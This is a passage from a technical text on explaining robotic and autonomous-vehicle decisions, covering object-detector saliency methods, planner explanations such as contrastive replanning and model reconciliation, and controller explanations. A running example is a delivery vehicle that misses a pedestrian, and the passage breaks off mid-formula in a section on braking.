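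On YOLOv3, the hottest point of the D-RISE map lay within the object's true bounding box in 97 per cent of cases, against 52 per cent for Grad-CAM. Maps that stay on the object score well on this measure even when the detector relies on the surroundings. A second experiment gives better evidence, because Petsiuk and colleagues knew in advance what the map should highlight. They trained a detector on images in which every fire hydrant had a coloured dot at the corner of its bounding box. When they moved the dot elsewhere, the detector reported a hydrant where there was only background, and the D-RISE map highlighted the dot.

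The main drawback of D-RISE is that it is slow. With 5,000 masks, it took about 70 seconds per image for YOLOv3 and 170 seconds for Faster R-CNN on a data-centre graphics processor, which is too slow for the passenger's 5-second answer. *PIEDet* (Xiang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on three sets of dark or hazy images. D-RISE took between 11 and 42 times as long as Grad-CAM but needed only about a tenth of the memory.

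Masked images also look unlike anything the detector saw in training, so its output may partly be a response to the masks themselves. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, warns that such tests depend on the size of the altered regions, what replaces them, and which class's confidence the tester measures. D-RISE also gives no negative values, so the carried boxes would appear only as the coolest part of a map for "person", and most readers look at the hottest part. Subtracting the map's average makes such regions easier to see.

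### Concepts and prototypes

A heat map shows which part of an image mattered, but not which property of that part. If a map for "light debris" highlights the carried boxes, the cause might be their colour, their straight edges or how they stick out from the body. Concept explanations test a property that someone has named in advance, such as "carrying a load".

A common procedure uses concept activation vectors. An engineer collects images that show the concept and others that do not, and records the activity they produce in one layer of the network. The engineer then fits a flat boundary between the two groups. The direction perpendicular to that boundary is the concept vector, v. The last step is to calculate how the person score y responds when the layer's activity h moves a little in that direction:

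sensitivity = ∇ₕy · v

If the sensitivity is negative in 90 out of 100 pedestrian images, the concept generally lowers the person score. This describes a whole group of images, which a single heat map cannot do.

The calculation is quick, but someone has to collect example images for every concept. The method can only find concepts that someone thought to test. It may also pick up something else that the example images share. If all the photographs of people with loads come from loading bays, the vector may represent loading bays rather than loads. Adding photographs from other places helps to separate the load from the background. Repeating the procedure with randomly chosen images shows how large a sensitivity can arise by chance.

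Prototypes are part of the detector from the start. In PIEDet, Xiang and colleagues' detector, each class has a prototype, a learned list of numbers that represents its typical features. At every location in the image, the detector compares the local features z with the prototype p for each class:

class score = σ(z · p + b)

Here b is an adjustment for the class, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. The detector uses these scores to choose its label, and they also form the heat map, so the explanation is largely introspective.

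In Xiang and colleagues' own tests, this design did not reduce accuracy. On a set of low-light photographs, it scored 69.1 per cent on the standard measure of detection accuracy, compared with 64.4 per cent for YOLOv8, an ordinary detector. Its maps were similar in quality to those of ODAM, a gradient method for individual detections, and were better or worse depending on the measure and the dataset. On the low-light images, they took about a third less time to produce than ODAM's.

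However, PIEDet produces one map per class, so two pedestrians in the same image share a map. A prototype is also only partly readable, because it is neither a picture nor a word. A weak match with the "person" prototype would show an engineer where the detector found too little resemblance, but the engineer would still have to work out that the carried boxes were responsible.

### Tracing an error to training examples

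Training-data tracing looks for the training images that pushed the network towards a particular error. During training, a network takes small steps that reduce its loss, a measure of error, on the images it is learning from. Each step also changes the loss on every other image. For a step on one training image, the effect on the missed pedestrian is approximately:

change in loss = −η × (g₁ · g₂)

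In this formula, η is the step size, g₁ is the gradient of the loss on the training image, and g₂ is the gradient of the loss on the image of the missed pedestrian. For example, if the model has only two parameters, with g₁ = (2, −1) and g₂ = (−1, 1), the dot product is −3. A step of 0.01 raises the loss on the pedestrian image by 0.03, so learning from that training image made the error slightly worse. An explainer can add up these effects over several saved stages of training and rank the training images by their totals.

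Petsiuk and colleagues cite a related technique, Koh and Liang's influence functions, as an aid to debugging. It estimates how the loss would change if the developers had left one image out of a training set of n images:

change in loss ≈ (1/n) g₂ᵀ H⁻¹ g₁

H is a matrix that describes how the gradients change as the parameters change, with one row and one column for every parameter. The version of YOLOv8 that Xiang and colleagues tested has about 11 million parameters, so its matrix would have roughly 125 trillion entries. Explainers therefore have to approximate H, and the formula itself is an approximation that may be inaccurate for deep networks.

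A more basic limitation for the delivery vehicle is that tracing can only rank images already in the training set. It might usefully find photographs of cardboard on the road labeled "light debris". But if the problem is that hardly any training images show people carrying boxes, no ranking will contain the missing photographs. An engineer has to discover that gap by searching the training set for such images and counting them.

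### Lidar and fused sensors

Masking is more natural in a lidar scan than in a photograph, where a grey patch used as a mask may resemble a grey object. A lidar scan consists of separate points in mostly empty space, and a laser pulse that hits nothing leaves no point, so a scan with some points removed still resembles a possible scan. The removal method by Schinagl and colleagues, described in the first section, uses this property.

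Distance matters more, however, because the number of points on an object falls roughly with the square of its distance. A person at 24 m returns about a sixth as many points as the same person at 10 m, so removing 20 points could erase the distant person and barely affect the near one. An explainer should therefore remove a fixed share of an object's points, or all points in a region of fixed size. If it compares bounding boxes as D-RISE does, it has to use their shared volume instead of their shared area.

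Many vehicles use detectors that combine camera and lidar data before deciding what an object is. Explaining a detector's result includes finding out which sensor it depended on, but testing the sensors one at a time can mislead. Suppose a detector gives a pedestrian a score of 0.80. The score is 0.75 without the camera data for that region and 0.74 without the lidar points, but 0.10 without both. Each sensor looks unimportant when tested alone because the other can replace it. The explainer therefore has to mask the same physical space in each sensor's data separately, and then in both together. It also needs an accurate record of how the camera and lidar are aligned, since a misalignment can cause a missed detection by itself and would not show in a heat map for either sensor.

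### Testing whether a heat map depends on the network

A heat map can look convincing but have little to do with what the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) points out that some heat maps look very similar to the output of a simple edge detector, which marks outlines and involves no training. The paper also introduces two tests for image classifiers.

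The model-randomisation test replaces the network's learned parameters with random values, layer by layer from the output back, and compares the new heat map with the original after each layer. The data-randomisation test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a network until it has memorised more than 95 per cent of them, then compares its heat maps with those of a properly trained network. If the maps barely change in these tests, the method that produced them cannot explain what the network has learned.

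Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed, and so did its combination with Grad-CAM. The result for Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, depended on the criterion. After several blocks of layers had been given random values, the shape of a bird was still visible, but the pattern of positive and negative scores no longer matched the original.

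Later work made these conclusions less clear-cut. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the model test with images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes both tests as necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass them and still be useless for a practical task.

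For detectors, Petsiuk and colleagues report that D-RISE maps became unintelligible when they randomised the parameters, as they should. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) tested four gradient methods on three detectors and found that the outcome depended more on the detector than on the method. All four methods did well on EfficientDet-D0, the newest of the three. On Faster R-CNN, guided backpropagation produced a checkerboard pattern that made the maps look similar after randomisation. The paper counts every combination as a pass in its text but describes Faster R-CNN as failing in its captions. The model randomisation test used only 15 images, so an engineer should repeat it on the detector in use.

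More recent papers on detectors often report other measures. *EIVE* (2026), which studies transformer-based detectors, measures how quickly the detection strengthens or weakens as regions of the image appear or disappear. It also checks whether the heat map falls on the object. In one test, the hottest point was on the object in about 85 per cent of cases. These results are useful, but a map that merely traced the object's outline could also do well on the second measure.

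Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information across them, have given mixed results in randomisation tests. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that the heat maps of its own model, HiT, changed greatly after randomisation. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of a transformer for medical images, the result depended on the similarity measure. The model's built-in map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original after randomisation, which looks like a clear failure, but only 10.9 per cent of the most important patches stayed the same, close to the 10 per cent expected by chance.

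*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) found the opposite pattern on VGG16, an older convolutional network. Two measures showed almost no change in the maps from the SplitLRP method, with similarities of about 0.99 and 1.00, while a third, structural similarity, fell to between 0.45 and 0.56. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out structural similarity because earlier work found that it can stay deceptively high, and relies on the same two measures that barely changed for SplitLRP. SplitLRP could therefore pass or fail a test depending only on which measure the tester chooses. It is safer to choose several measures before the test and compare each result with the value expected by chance.

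Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, applied five explanation methods to 11 networks, including two vision transformers, and found that in most comparisons the heat maps of larger networks matched the regions marked by people no better than those of smaller ones. Prior training on other images made the maps depend more on what the network had learned, but did not consistently make them match the marked regions better. The worst results came from chest X-rays in which the marked region covered an average of 1.4 per cent of the image. Almost none of the most important pixels fell inside that region, even for networks that classified the images fairly well. A distant pedestrian also covers a very small part of the image, so an engineer should be cautious about heat maps of people 24 m away.

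### The missed pedestrian

Before making a heat map of a missed object, it helps to find out which step of the detector lost it. Miller and colleagues distinguish five possibilities:

- No candidate bounding box covered the object.
- A candidate covered it, but the detector then moved the bounding box away.
- The detector gave the object to another class.
- The detector treated it as background.
- A correct detection existed, but the detector discarded it as a duplicate of a badly placed one.

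The delivery vehicle's error is the third kind, because the detector located the object and labelled it "light debris". On COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, the classification step caused 77.5 per cent of Faster R-CNN's misses and 94 per cent of RetinaNet's. The causes differed in images from robots. When a humanoid robot saw household objects from unusual angles, the most common cause was confusion between classes. For robots exploring underground, 83 to 95 per cent of misses came from treating an object as background. A manufacturer should therefore run this analysis on its own recordings.

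The pedestrian was a difficult case for a detector. *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (2016) sorted 148 missed pedestrians by cause and found that small and partly hidden people remained a significant problem. Petsiuk and colleagues averaged D-RISE maps over many images and found that detectors recognised people mainly by the upper body, which carried boxes tend to cover.

To test the effect of the carried boxes directly, an engineer paints over them with pixels from the surrounding road and runs the detector again. The person score rises from 0.31 to 0.72, well above the threshold of 0.50. Painting over the boxes does not reveal the body behind them, so the higher score suggests that the boxes counted against "person" and did not merely hide the torso. The engineer should repeat the test with other replacement pixels, in case the first ones looked like clothing. Painting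 over an equally large patch of road should leave the score close to 0.31.

If these checks succeed, they support the claim that the carried boxes lowered the person score in this image, but they do not explain why training produced a detector that responds this way. Miller and colleagues suspected that a lack of training images from unusual angles caused some of the confusion in the humanoid robot's images, but this was an inference. For the delivery vehicle, the engineer could count the training images of people carrying loads, trace the influence of the debris images, and retrain the detector with more photographs of such people. An improvement after retraining would be the best evidence of the three, because it would come from changing the training data.

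One image also cannot show how often the error happens, so the engineer needs many recordings of people with and without loads, like the pairs in the maintenance requirement. The engineer should calculate the miss rate from all recordings of people carrying loads, because recordings chosen because the detector failed on them would exaggerate it.

People can only ask about a missed object if they know it was missed, which was obvious here because of the contact with the pedestrian. *Did You Miss the Sign?* (2019) describes a separate alarm that checks a detector's feature maps for traffic signs the detector may have missed. Miller and colleagues suggest a similar warning for two-stage detectors, which goes off when the first stage finds a likely object but the second stage outputs nothing. Such alarms could select recordings for an engineer to explain before an accident occurs.

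### Choosing a method, or a confidence value instead

Sometimes a confidence value is more useful than any of these explanations. It is calibrated if it matches how often the detector is right, so about 31 per cent of all objects with a calibrated person score of 0.31 would be people. Raw scores from neural networks are often not calibrated, so engineers compare them with the true labels of recordings kept out of training and fit a correction.

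A remote operator who must decide at once whether to stop the vehicle needs to know how likely the object is to be a person, and a heat map cannot show that. If the delivery vehicle's score of 0.31 had been calibrated, it would have meant that nearly one in three objects with that score was a person. The detector passed on only the label "light debris", so the planner never received the score.

Calibration holds only for conditions like those in the recordings. If the recordings included few people carrying loads, a score of 0.31 could greatly understate the danger in this situation. A confidence value also doesn't explain the error, so the maintenance engineer would still need the other methods.

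| Question about perception | Suitable method | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which regions raised the score for this label? | Grad-CAM for a single detection | Access to the network; one pass forwards and one back | Coarse, and hides regions that lowered the score |
| Which regions does the detector need for this bounding box and label? | D-RISE | Thousands of runs, or one to three minutes per image | Masked images look unnatural |
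| Why did the detector miss this object? | Check of the detector's internal steps, then masking of suspected regions | Candidate bounding boxes and their scores | Covers one image only |
| Does carrying a load generally lower the person score? | Concept vectors, confirmed with paired recordings | Example images of the concept | May pick up something else the examples share |
| Where did the image resemble the class "person"? | Prototypes | A detector designed to use them | One map for all people in PIEDet |
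| Which training images contributed to the error? | Training-data tracing | Training images and their gradients | Cannot show which images are missing |
| Did the result depend on the camera or the lidar? | Masking of each sensor, then both | Accurate alignment between sensors | More runs for every region |
| How likely is it that this object is a person? | Calibrated confidence value | Labelled recordings from similar conditions | Gives no reason |

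## Explaining planners

The delivery vehicle's planner chose by comparing costs that engineers had set, so its decision is easier to explain than the detector's output. Most planners work from an explicit model that lists the available actions, the conditions and effects of each, the starting situation, the goal and the costs. An explainer can read this model, change it and run the planner again. Policies learned by trial and error and planners built on language models usually lack such a model, so most of the following methods do not apply to them directly.

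### Planning again with the foil

In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), Krarup, Krivic and colleagues showed 15 people videos of plans in three scenarios and collected 168 questions about them. Of these, 157 began with "why", and 151 asked why the plan was one way rather than another. The most common type, with 75 questions, asked why the plan contained a particular action, and another 35 questions asked why it used one action rather than a different one. The participants already knew the planning model well, so newcomers might ask more about how the system works in general.

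Krarup and colleagues answer such questions by turning the foil into a constraint:

1. The user selects a type of question and fills in the actions or times concerned.
2. The explainer adds a constraint to the planning model that forces the plan to include the foil.
3. The same planner solves the changed model.
4. A separate program checks that the new plan is also valid in the original model.
5. The interface displays both plans side by side, with their costs and the differences between them.

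The user can then add further constraints or return to an earlier version of the model.

In their example, two warehouse robots called Tom and Jerry have to store two pallets. In the original plan Jerry carries both, which takes 20.003 units of time. A user asks why Tom does not load the second pallet, since it passes that pallet early on. The explainer adds a fact to the model that becomes true only when Tom loads the pallet, and makes this fact part of the goal. The new plan takes 23.502 units, so the answer is that using Tom would take about 3.5 units longer.

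How long a foil takes depends on how the explainer words the constraint. When a user asks why Tom does not prepare shelf 4, the planner inserts that action where it serves no purpose, and the plan takes 23.004 units. Krarup and colleagues therefore offer a stricter constraint that requires the action to contribute to the goal. The resulting plan takes 29.003 units, but Tom only uses shelf 4 to put a pallet down and pick it up again. A user could reasonably reject both plans as answers.

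Planning again can also be slow. In tests with randomly generated questions on standard planning problems, the median extra time was below 4 seconds for every problem. However, one question added 117 seconds, another saved 245 seconds, and on some problems the planner found no plan in the time allowed after the explainer forbade an action. To answer a passenger within 5 seconds, a system needs a planner that normally finishes in a fraction of a second, as a planner that chooses manoeuvres for a moving vehicle must.

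For the delivery vehicle, the explainer can force "move over" by forbidding the planner to keep the lane. It can also run the planner with the correct label. Suppose the penalty for driving towards a person is 1,000.

| Planner run | Cost of keeping the lane | Cost of moving over | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded inputs at 24 m | 4 | 6 | Keep the lane |
| Same inputs, keeping the lane forbidden | Forbidden | 6 | Move over |
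| Label changed to "person" | 1,001 | 6 | Move over |
| Recorded inputs at 12 m, keeping the lane forbidden | Forbidden | Not possible | No plan |

The answer to "Why did the vehicle keep its lane rather than move over?" is that moving over would have cost 6, while keeping the lane cost 4. This describes the planner correctly, but the costs depend on a wrong label from perception. With the right label, keeping the lane would have cost 1 for delay and 1,000 for the person, and the planner would have chosen to move over. Constraints like those Krarup and colleagues use restrict the plans but don't change the planner's information about the world, so an engineer couldn't find the wrong label through any sequence of such questions. The engineer also has to change the planner's inputs one at a time and see which change reverses the choice. The explanation given to the passenger should then name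 that input.

The user and the planner must also share a vocabulary. If the planner can only keep the lane or move over, "Why didn't you stop?" does not correspond to any constraint, and the explainer should report the mismatch instead of answering a different question.

Finally, a comparison of two plans describes the planning model, not the search. The warehouse planner may never have evaluated a plan that gives Tom the second pallet, and because planners often stop at a plan that is good but not optimal, the forced plan can be better than the original. In that case, the correct explanation is that the planner missed a better option. The warehouse explanation is post-hoc, whereas the delivery vehicle's planner actually compared 4 with 6.

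### Correcting the listener's model

A plan can be the best one available and still puzzle somebody whose picture of the situation is different. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, treat an explanation as a set of corrections to the listener's model. The method, called model reconciliation, starts with a plan π that is optimal in the planner's model, P, and with the listener's model, L. Each correction changes one element of L to match P. The explainer searches for the smallest set of corrections that turns L into a model L′ in which

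cost of π = lowest cost of any plan

In one example, a robot called Fetch has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives. A person who does not know this expects the robot to pick up a block, drive and put the block down, and sees no reason for the "tuck" action. Correcting the person's model with one fact, that driving requires a tucked arm, makes the robot's plan optimal in that model.

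That explanation can stop working when the person learns more. If they later find out that driving also requires a lowered torso, but do not know that tucking the arm also lowers the torso, they will expect a separate action for it and the plan will look wrong again. Chakraborti and colleagues define a second, usually longer kind of explanation that stays valid whatever other differences the person discovers. For Fetch, it has two parts: driving requires a lowered torso, and tucking the arm lowers it.

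The passenger in the delivery vehicle might differ from the planner on three points:

| Element | Passenger's model | Planner's model |
|---|---|---|
| Object in the lane | Person, penalty 1,000 | Light debris, penalty 3 |
| Cost of delay | 0 | 1 |
| Cost of moving over | 3.5 | 6 |

In the passenger's model, keeping the lane costs 1,000 and moving over costs 3.5. Correcting the model to show that the object is light debris lowers the cost of keeping the lane to 3, so this single correction is the smallest explanation. But if the passenger then learned that delay costs 1, keeping the lane would cost 4 and moving over would again look better. To remain valid after this discovery, the explanation must also include the true cost of moving over, which is 6, but it doesn't need to include the cost of delay.

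However, the passenger was right about the person. Chakraborti and colleagues allow only corrections that agree with the planner's model, and point out that without this rule a robot could deceive people. The rule doesn't protect people when the planner's model is wrong, because reconciliation then replaces a true belief with a false one. The explainer should word the correction as a statement about the planner, such as "the planner treated the object as light debris", rather than as a fact about the road.

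Reconciliation shortens some explanations much more than others. Chakraborti and colleagues created listeners' models by randomly deleting conditions and effects from the planner's model. In problems about stacking blocks, with ten differences between the models, two or three corrections were enough. In delivery problems with five differences, the smallest exact explanation needed four or all five corrections. The search also slows as the models diverge. On one block-stacking problem, it took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten.

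The largest practical obstacle is that the listener's model is usually unknown. Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the explainer has this model, in the same format as the planner's, and that the listener can plan as well as the software. They acknowledge that a real system would have to learn the model, or start with several possible models and narrow them down in conversation. A wrong guess can leave the listener with no explanation. For example, if the explainer wrongly assumed that the passenger already knew about the label and the costs, it would find nothing to correct.

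Even with a known model, counting corrections may not settle which explanation to give. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a survey, notes that there can be several smallest explanations and that users value them differently even where they are equivalent in theory. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on planning, reports that the idea of explaining through corrections has been extended to models with uncertain outcomes and to logic programs.

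A manufacturer could write a standard model for each type of listener, based on interviews, and let people correct it by asking questions. If even that is impractical, contrastive replanning is the safer choice, because Krarup and colleagues do not assume the software knows what the user believes. The user's question shows which expectation the explanation must address.

### Tracing beliefs, goals and plan rules

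Some robots choose their actions with a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, a program that stores three kinds of data: "beliefs" (information about the world), "desires" (goals) and "intentions" (the plans it is carrying out). A programmer writes plan rules in advance, each with a triggering event, a condition and a list of steps. The agent selects a rule when the rule's event occurs and its condition is true according to the stored beliefs.

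Koeman, Dennis and colleagues, in *The "Why did you do that?" Button*, built an explainer for agents written in a BDI language called Gwendolen. While the agent runs, the explainer logs each new belief, selected rule and executed action. To answer a question, it works backwards from the action to the rule that contained it, then to the beliefs and the event that led the agent to select that rule. By default it stops there, and the user can click on a belief to find out where it came from. The log gives each intention a number because an agent may work on several at once, and the explainer could otherwise attribute an action to the wrong goal. A dictionary for each application turns the program's symbols into ordinary sentences.

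If the delivery vehicle used such an agent, the trace might be:

1. The vehicle kept its lane because the agent had selected the rule for light debris.
2. The agent selected that rule because, according to its beliefs, the object was light debris and keeping the lane cost less than moving over.
3. The belief about the object came from perception.

Under Koeman and colleagues' rules, a chain ends when it reaches perception. The trace correctly identifies the belief the decision depended on but doesn't show that the belief was false, so an engineer has to examine the detector next.

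A trace is introspective, but it records only what happened, so it does not directly explain why the agent did not take a particular action. Koeman and colleagues left such "why not" questions to later work. They tested their prototype on tutorial programs and on a program for an unmanned aircraft that inspects oil rigs. The aircraft program's developers considered the explanations useful for its users, but the users had not yet evaluated them.

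### Dry runs

A dry run fills part of this gap. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) describes a rover that measures radiation in a nuclear waste store. An inspector asks, "Why can't you go to Waypoint X?" The explainer sends the instruction "go to Waypoint X" to the rover's BDI agent, which tries to select a suitable rule. This fails because the waypoint is closer to a storage drum than the rules allow, and the explainer gives that as the reason.

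The design requires all sensor information to reach the part of the system that contains the agent and the explainer, so that nothing relevant to a decision is missing. It also requires modifying the agent's reasoning cycle so that the explainer can start it for a hypothetical instruction. The paper describes this design but does not implement it.

Someone might ask why the delivery vehicle could not move over when it was 12 m from the person. A dry run of "move over" would fail because the action requires at least 16 m to remain. To do this dry run afterwards, the explainer has to restore the beliefs from that moment, because the vehicle is now stationary and the distance has changed. It also has to block every command to the motor, brakes and steering, and discard any beliefs that the dry run adds.

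Luckcuck and colleagues want inspectors to check in dry runs that a robot obeys its safety rules. A refusal in a dry run shows only that the agent would refuse in that situation. For Gwendolen agents, an existing program called a model checker can test a property of the agent's decisions exhaustively before the robot operates. Neither check covers bad sensor data, so a rover whose map omitted a drum could pass both and still drive too close to it.

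### When no path exists, or the search finds none

The planners discussed so far choose among separate actions, whereas a geometric motion planner looks for a continuous path around obstacles. Many such planners try random positions and join those with a clear path between them. If time runs out, the planner reports a failure, even though a path may still exist. The tree of attempted positions is also a poor explanation, since it may contain thousands of points and no single point accounts for the failure.

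Halilovic, Hasic and Krivic (2026), in *Ontology-Guided Reasoning for Affordance-Based Explanations of Robot Navigation*, look for a change in the surroundings that would help. Their imaginary robot librarian has a list of nearby objects and what can be done with each: a chair can be moved, a cabinet can be opened, a person can step aside. The explainer changes one object at a time in the robot's map, plans the route again and scores the change. If C₀ is the original cost of the route and C₁ is the cost after the change, then:

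- a change that makes an impossible route possible scores a fixed bonus;
- a change to a route that was already possible scores C₀ − C₁, or zero if the cost did not fall;
- a change that leaves the route impossible scores zero.

If opening the cabinet restores the route and moving a distant cart has no effect, the robot asks a visitor to open the cabinet. This request is more useful than a report that planning failed, because the visitor can act on it.

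Halilovic and colleagues generated 1,000 simulated grid worlds. In those with at least one relevant object, an average of 77.5 per cent of the method's top two suggestions were relevant, compared with 60.6 per cent for a simpler method that ranked objects by closeness to the direct route. The advantage grew with the number of irrelevant objects. With eight additional ones in each world, the figures were 87.7 and 56.9 per cent.

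The comparison favours the new method because the benchmark counts changes that improve the route as correct, and the method ranks changes by that improvement. The tests also assumed perfect perception and did not involve a real robot or users. Another limitation is that the method changes only one object at a time. If two chairs block the only corridor, moving just one leaves the route impossible, so both score zero. An explainer should then try pairs of changes, although 20 possible changes form 190 pairs. Halilovic and colleagues also cite 2024 work by Liu and Brandão on explaining motion planners' failures in terms of the environment.

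Planning becomes harder still when a problem mixes separate actions with quantities that change continuously, such as speed or battery charge. Sarwar (2025) points out in the doctoral thesis *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* that such problems are undecidable in general, so no algorithm can settle every case. When a planner fails to find a plan, the failure alone doesn't show whether the task is impossible or the search was inadequate, so an explanation must not present it as proof that no plan exists.

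Sarwar proposes using bounded reachability analysis to prove that no plan exists. This analysis computes the states the system can reach within a set limit. If the goal is not among them, no plan exists within that limit, though a longer plan might still succeed.

The thesis also looks for reasons why a problem has no solution. One approach uses an irreducible infeasible set, a group of constraints that cannot all hold together, but any of which could be dropped to make the rest possible. For the delivery vehicle at 12 m, such a set could be:

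- The manoeuvre starts 12 m from the person.
- Moving over takes 16 m at the current speed.
- The vehicle must finish moving over before it reaches the person.

The braking limit of 3 m/s² is not in the set, because the conflict remains without it. An engineer can use the set to see which limits to examine, but not which one to change. A problem may contain several such sets, so resolving one conflict may leave another.

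Sarwar's other approach finds waypoints that every possible plan must pass through and determines which of them the system cannot reach. Suppose that every route to a customer crosses the same bridge. If the battery cannot take the vehicle that far, "the charge is too low to reach the bridge" is a better explanation than a list of failed routes.

### What people made of the explanations

Studies with users only partly support contrastive explanations. In *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020) recruited 100 people through an online labour market. Each participant saw routes on three 10-by-10 grid maps, with seven kinds of explanation for each route, and used five-point scales to rate their understanding and their trust that the explanation was correct. Some explanations only stated a move, while others added that it led to the shortest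 route or to the one with the most options later on.

Another version described only the moves at critical squares, where the choice made a large difference. At one square in the paper's worked example, the expected remaining distance was about 5.7 after moving east and 9.7 after moving south. The gap of 4 exceeded the example's threshold of zero, so the square was critical.

Adding a reason to a single move raised participants' ratings of their understanding. The reason "because it leads to the shortest route" also clearly raised trust, while the reason about later options hardly did. Explaining only the critical squares lowered understanding compared with listing every move, although participants spent less time on the shorter explanation. The full list was preferred by 57.7 per cent of participants and the shorter one by 26.3 per cent.

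The version that combined both reasons with the selection of critical squares did not increase understanding, although Chen and colleagues had expected it to. They still report in their summary that contrastive explanations increase understanding, which fits the reasons for single moves better than the combined version. None of the explanations named the rejected move, so the study did not test a full answer to "why east rather than south?" The statistical test also treated all 2,100 ratings as independent, although each person gave 21 of them, which can make differences look more certain than they are. Omeiza and Kunze's study is stronger evidence on understanding because it tested people instead of asking them how well they understood. Its contrastive group performed best in most categories.

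Selecting critical decisions would have failed in the delivery case for another reason. The planner's two options had costs of 4 and 6, a gap of 2, so a threshold of 5 would have left this decision out of the explanation. With the correct label, the gap would have been 995. Selection based on the planner's costs can therefore omit an important decision when a wrong label makes the gap look small.

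*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) studied when a home robot should explain itself and what the explanation should include. In an online survey, 33 people from academic institutions read up to six descriptions of a kitchen robot doing something unexpected, with one still image of the scene. In one description, someone asks the robot to put used cups in the dishwasher, and it goes to the dishwasher first instead of collecting the cups. Participants rated their surprise from 1 to 5, said whether they wanted an explanation, and rated the usefulness of six explanations.

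Each additional point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.9 to 5.6). This is a smaller effect than the paper's phrase "three times as likely" suggests. If the ratings entered the model as the numbers 1 to 5, the estimated probability of wanting an explanation rises from about 42 per cent at a rating of 1 to 71 per cent at 2 and 89 per cent at 3, so even people who were not surprised often wanted one.

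| Content of the explanation | Mean usefulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| The circumstances that mattered | 4.38 |
| The same, plus an unnecessary further action | 4.06 |
| Extensive current beliefs | 3.88 |
| Extensive current intentions | 3.34 |
| The overall goal | 1.59 |
| The action alone | 1.53 |

These results suggest that the robot should explain that the dishwasher door is closed and must be open before it brings the cups. Saying "I am cleaning the kitchen" would help little. The sample was small, and most participants were between 25 and 34. Reading about a robot may also feel different from living with one.

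Wang and colleagues turned the results into two algorithms for BDI agents and demonstrated them in a simulated household. The first keeps a list of the actions a user expects after each action. If the next action is not on the list, the algorithm triggers an explanation and adds the action to the list so that the robot does not explain it every time. The second collects the conditions behind the current intention, along with the next steps up to the one that changes any of those conditions.

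The trigger would have missed the delivery vehicle's error, because continuing in the same lane is ordinary and would have been on the list. The passenger was surprised by seeing a person ahead. A vehicle therefore also needs triggers based on events, such as hard braking or a sudden change of label, and a button the passenger can press to ask for an explanation.

### Choosing a method by the access it needs

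| Method | When it applies | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive replanning | The user names an alternative that the planner could represent | Ability to add constraints and rerun the planner; its internal code can stay closed |
| Model reconciliation | The plan is optimal, and the listener's misunderstanding is known or can be estimated | The full planning model, a listener's model in the same format, and a way to check optimality |
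| BDI trace | Somebody asks why the agent acted as it did | Logging inside the agent while it runs, plus a dictionary for readable answers |
| Dry run | Somebody asks why the agent cannot do something | A modified reasoning cycle that can test an instruction without executing it |
| Changes to the map | A route is blocked or unexpectedly long | The map, a list of possible changes, and repeated planning |
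| Infeasible constraints and waypoints | No plan appears to exist | The equations and limits of the problem, and a solver that can analyse them |

A manufacturer can still use replanning and changes to the map to explain a supplier's closed-source planner, provided the contract allows it to alter the inputs. BDI traces have to be part of the design, because nobody can reconstruct an unlogged rule choice with certainty after an accident.

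Every method that reruns the planner also depends on a record of the original inputs. For each decision, the delivery vehicle should store the label, the distance, the costs, the available manoeuvres, the software version and the starting value of any random number generator. An engineer should first rerun the planner on the unchanged records. If the planner does not choose to keep the lane at a cost of 4, the records are incomplete or the software has changed, and comparisons with other plans would not explain the original decision.

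## Explaining controllers and learned policies

Many controllers calculate their commands by solving an optimisation problem, and an explainer can read that problem's objective and limits much as it reads a planner's. Other controllers use a neural network that has learned a policy by trial and error. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every situation. A learned policy has no explicit limits to read, so engineers need other methods to explain it.

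### Active limits and their multipliers

Model predictive control (MPC) is a common kind of optimising controller. At each step, it measures the state of the system, predicts the next H steps and searches for the commands with the lowest total cost:

minimise Σₖ cost(xₖ, uₖ), for k = 0 to H − 1

subject to xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ) and gᵢ(xₖ, uₖ) ≤ 0

Here x is the state, u is the command, f predicts how the system moves, and each gᵢ is a limit, for example on braking. The controller applies only the first command, then takes a new measurement and solves the problem again.

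A limit is active if the solution lies exactly on it. Each limit also has a multiplier, λ, which is the rate at which the lowest achievable cost falls as the limit is loosened. At the solution:

∇cost + Σᵢ λᵢ∇gᵢ = 0, with λᵢ ≥ 0 and λᵢgᵢ = 0

The first equation means that any small change that would lower the cost would also break an active limit. The last condition makes the multiplier zero for every limit the solution does not reach, so a positive multiplier identifies a limit that helped determine the command.

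A controller may act because it predicts that a limit will be exceeded later. *Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif, 2026) gives the example of a greenhouse that must stay below 25°C. The temperature is 22°C, but the forecast sunshine would raise it to 28°C three steps later, so the controller starts cooling now. An explainer that uses only current readings will find no reason for this. The event log of such a controller should therefore store the predicted states as well as the command.

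### The braking command

When the detector finally output "person", the delivery vehicle's controller had to make the contact speed as low as possible with a braking rate b of at most 3 m/s². At 8 m/s and 10 m from the person, that speed is:

contact speed = √(8² − 2 × b × 10)

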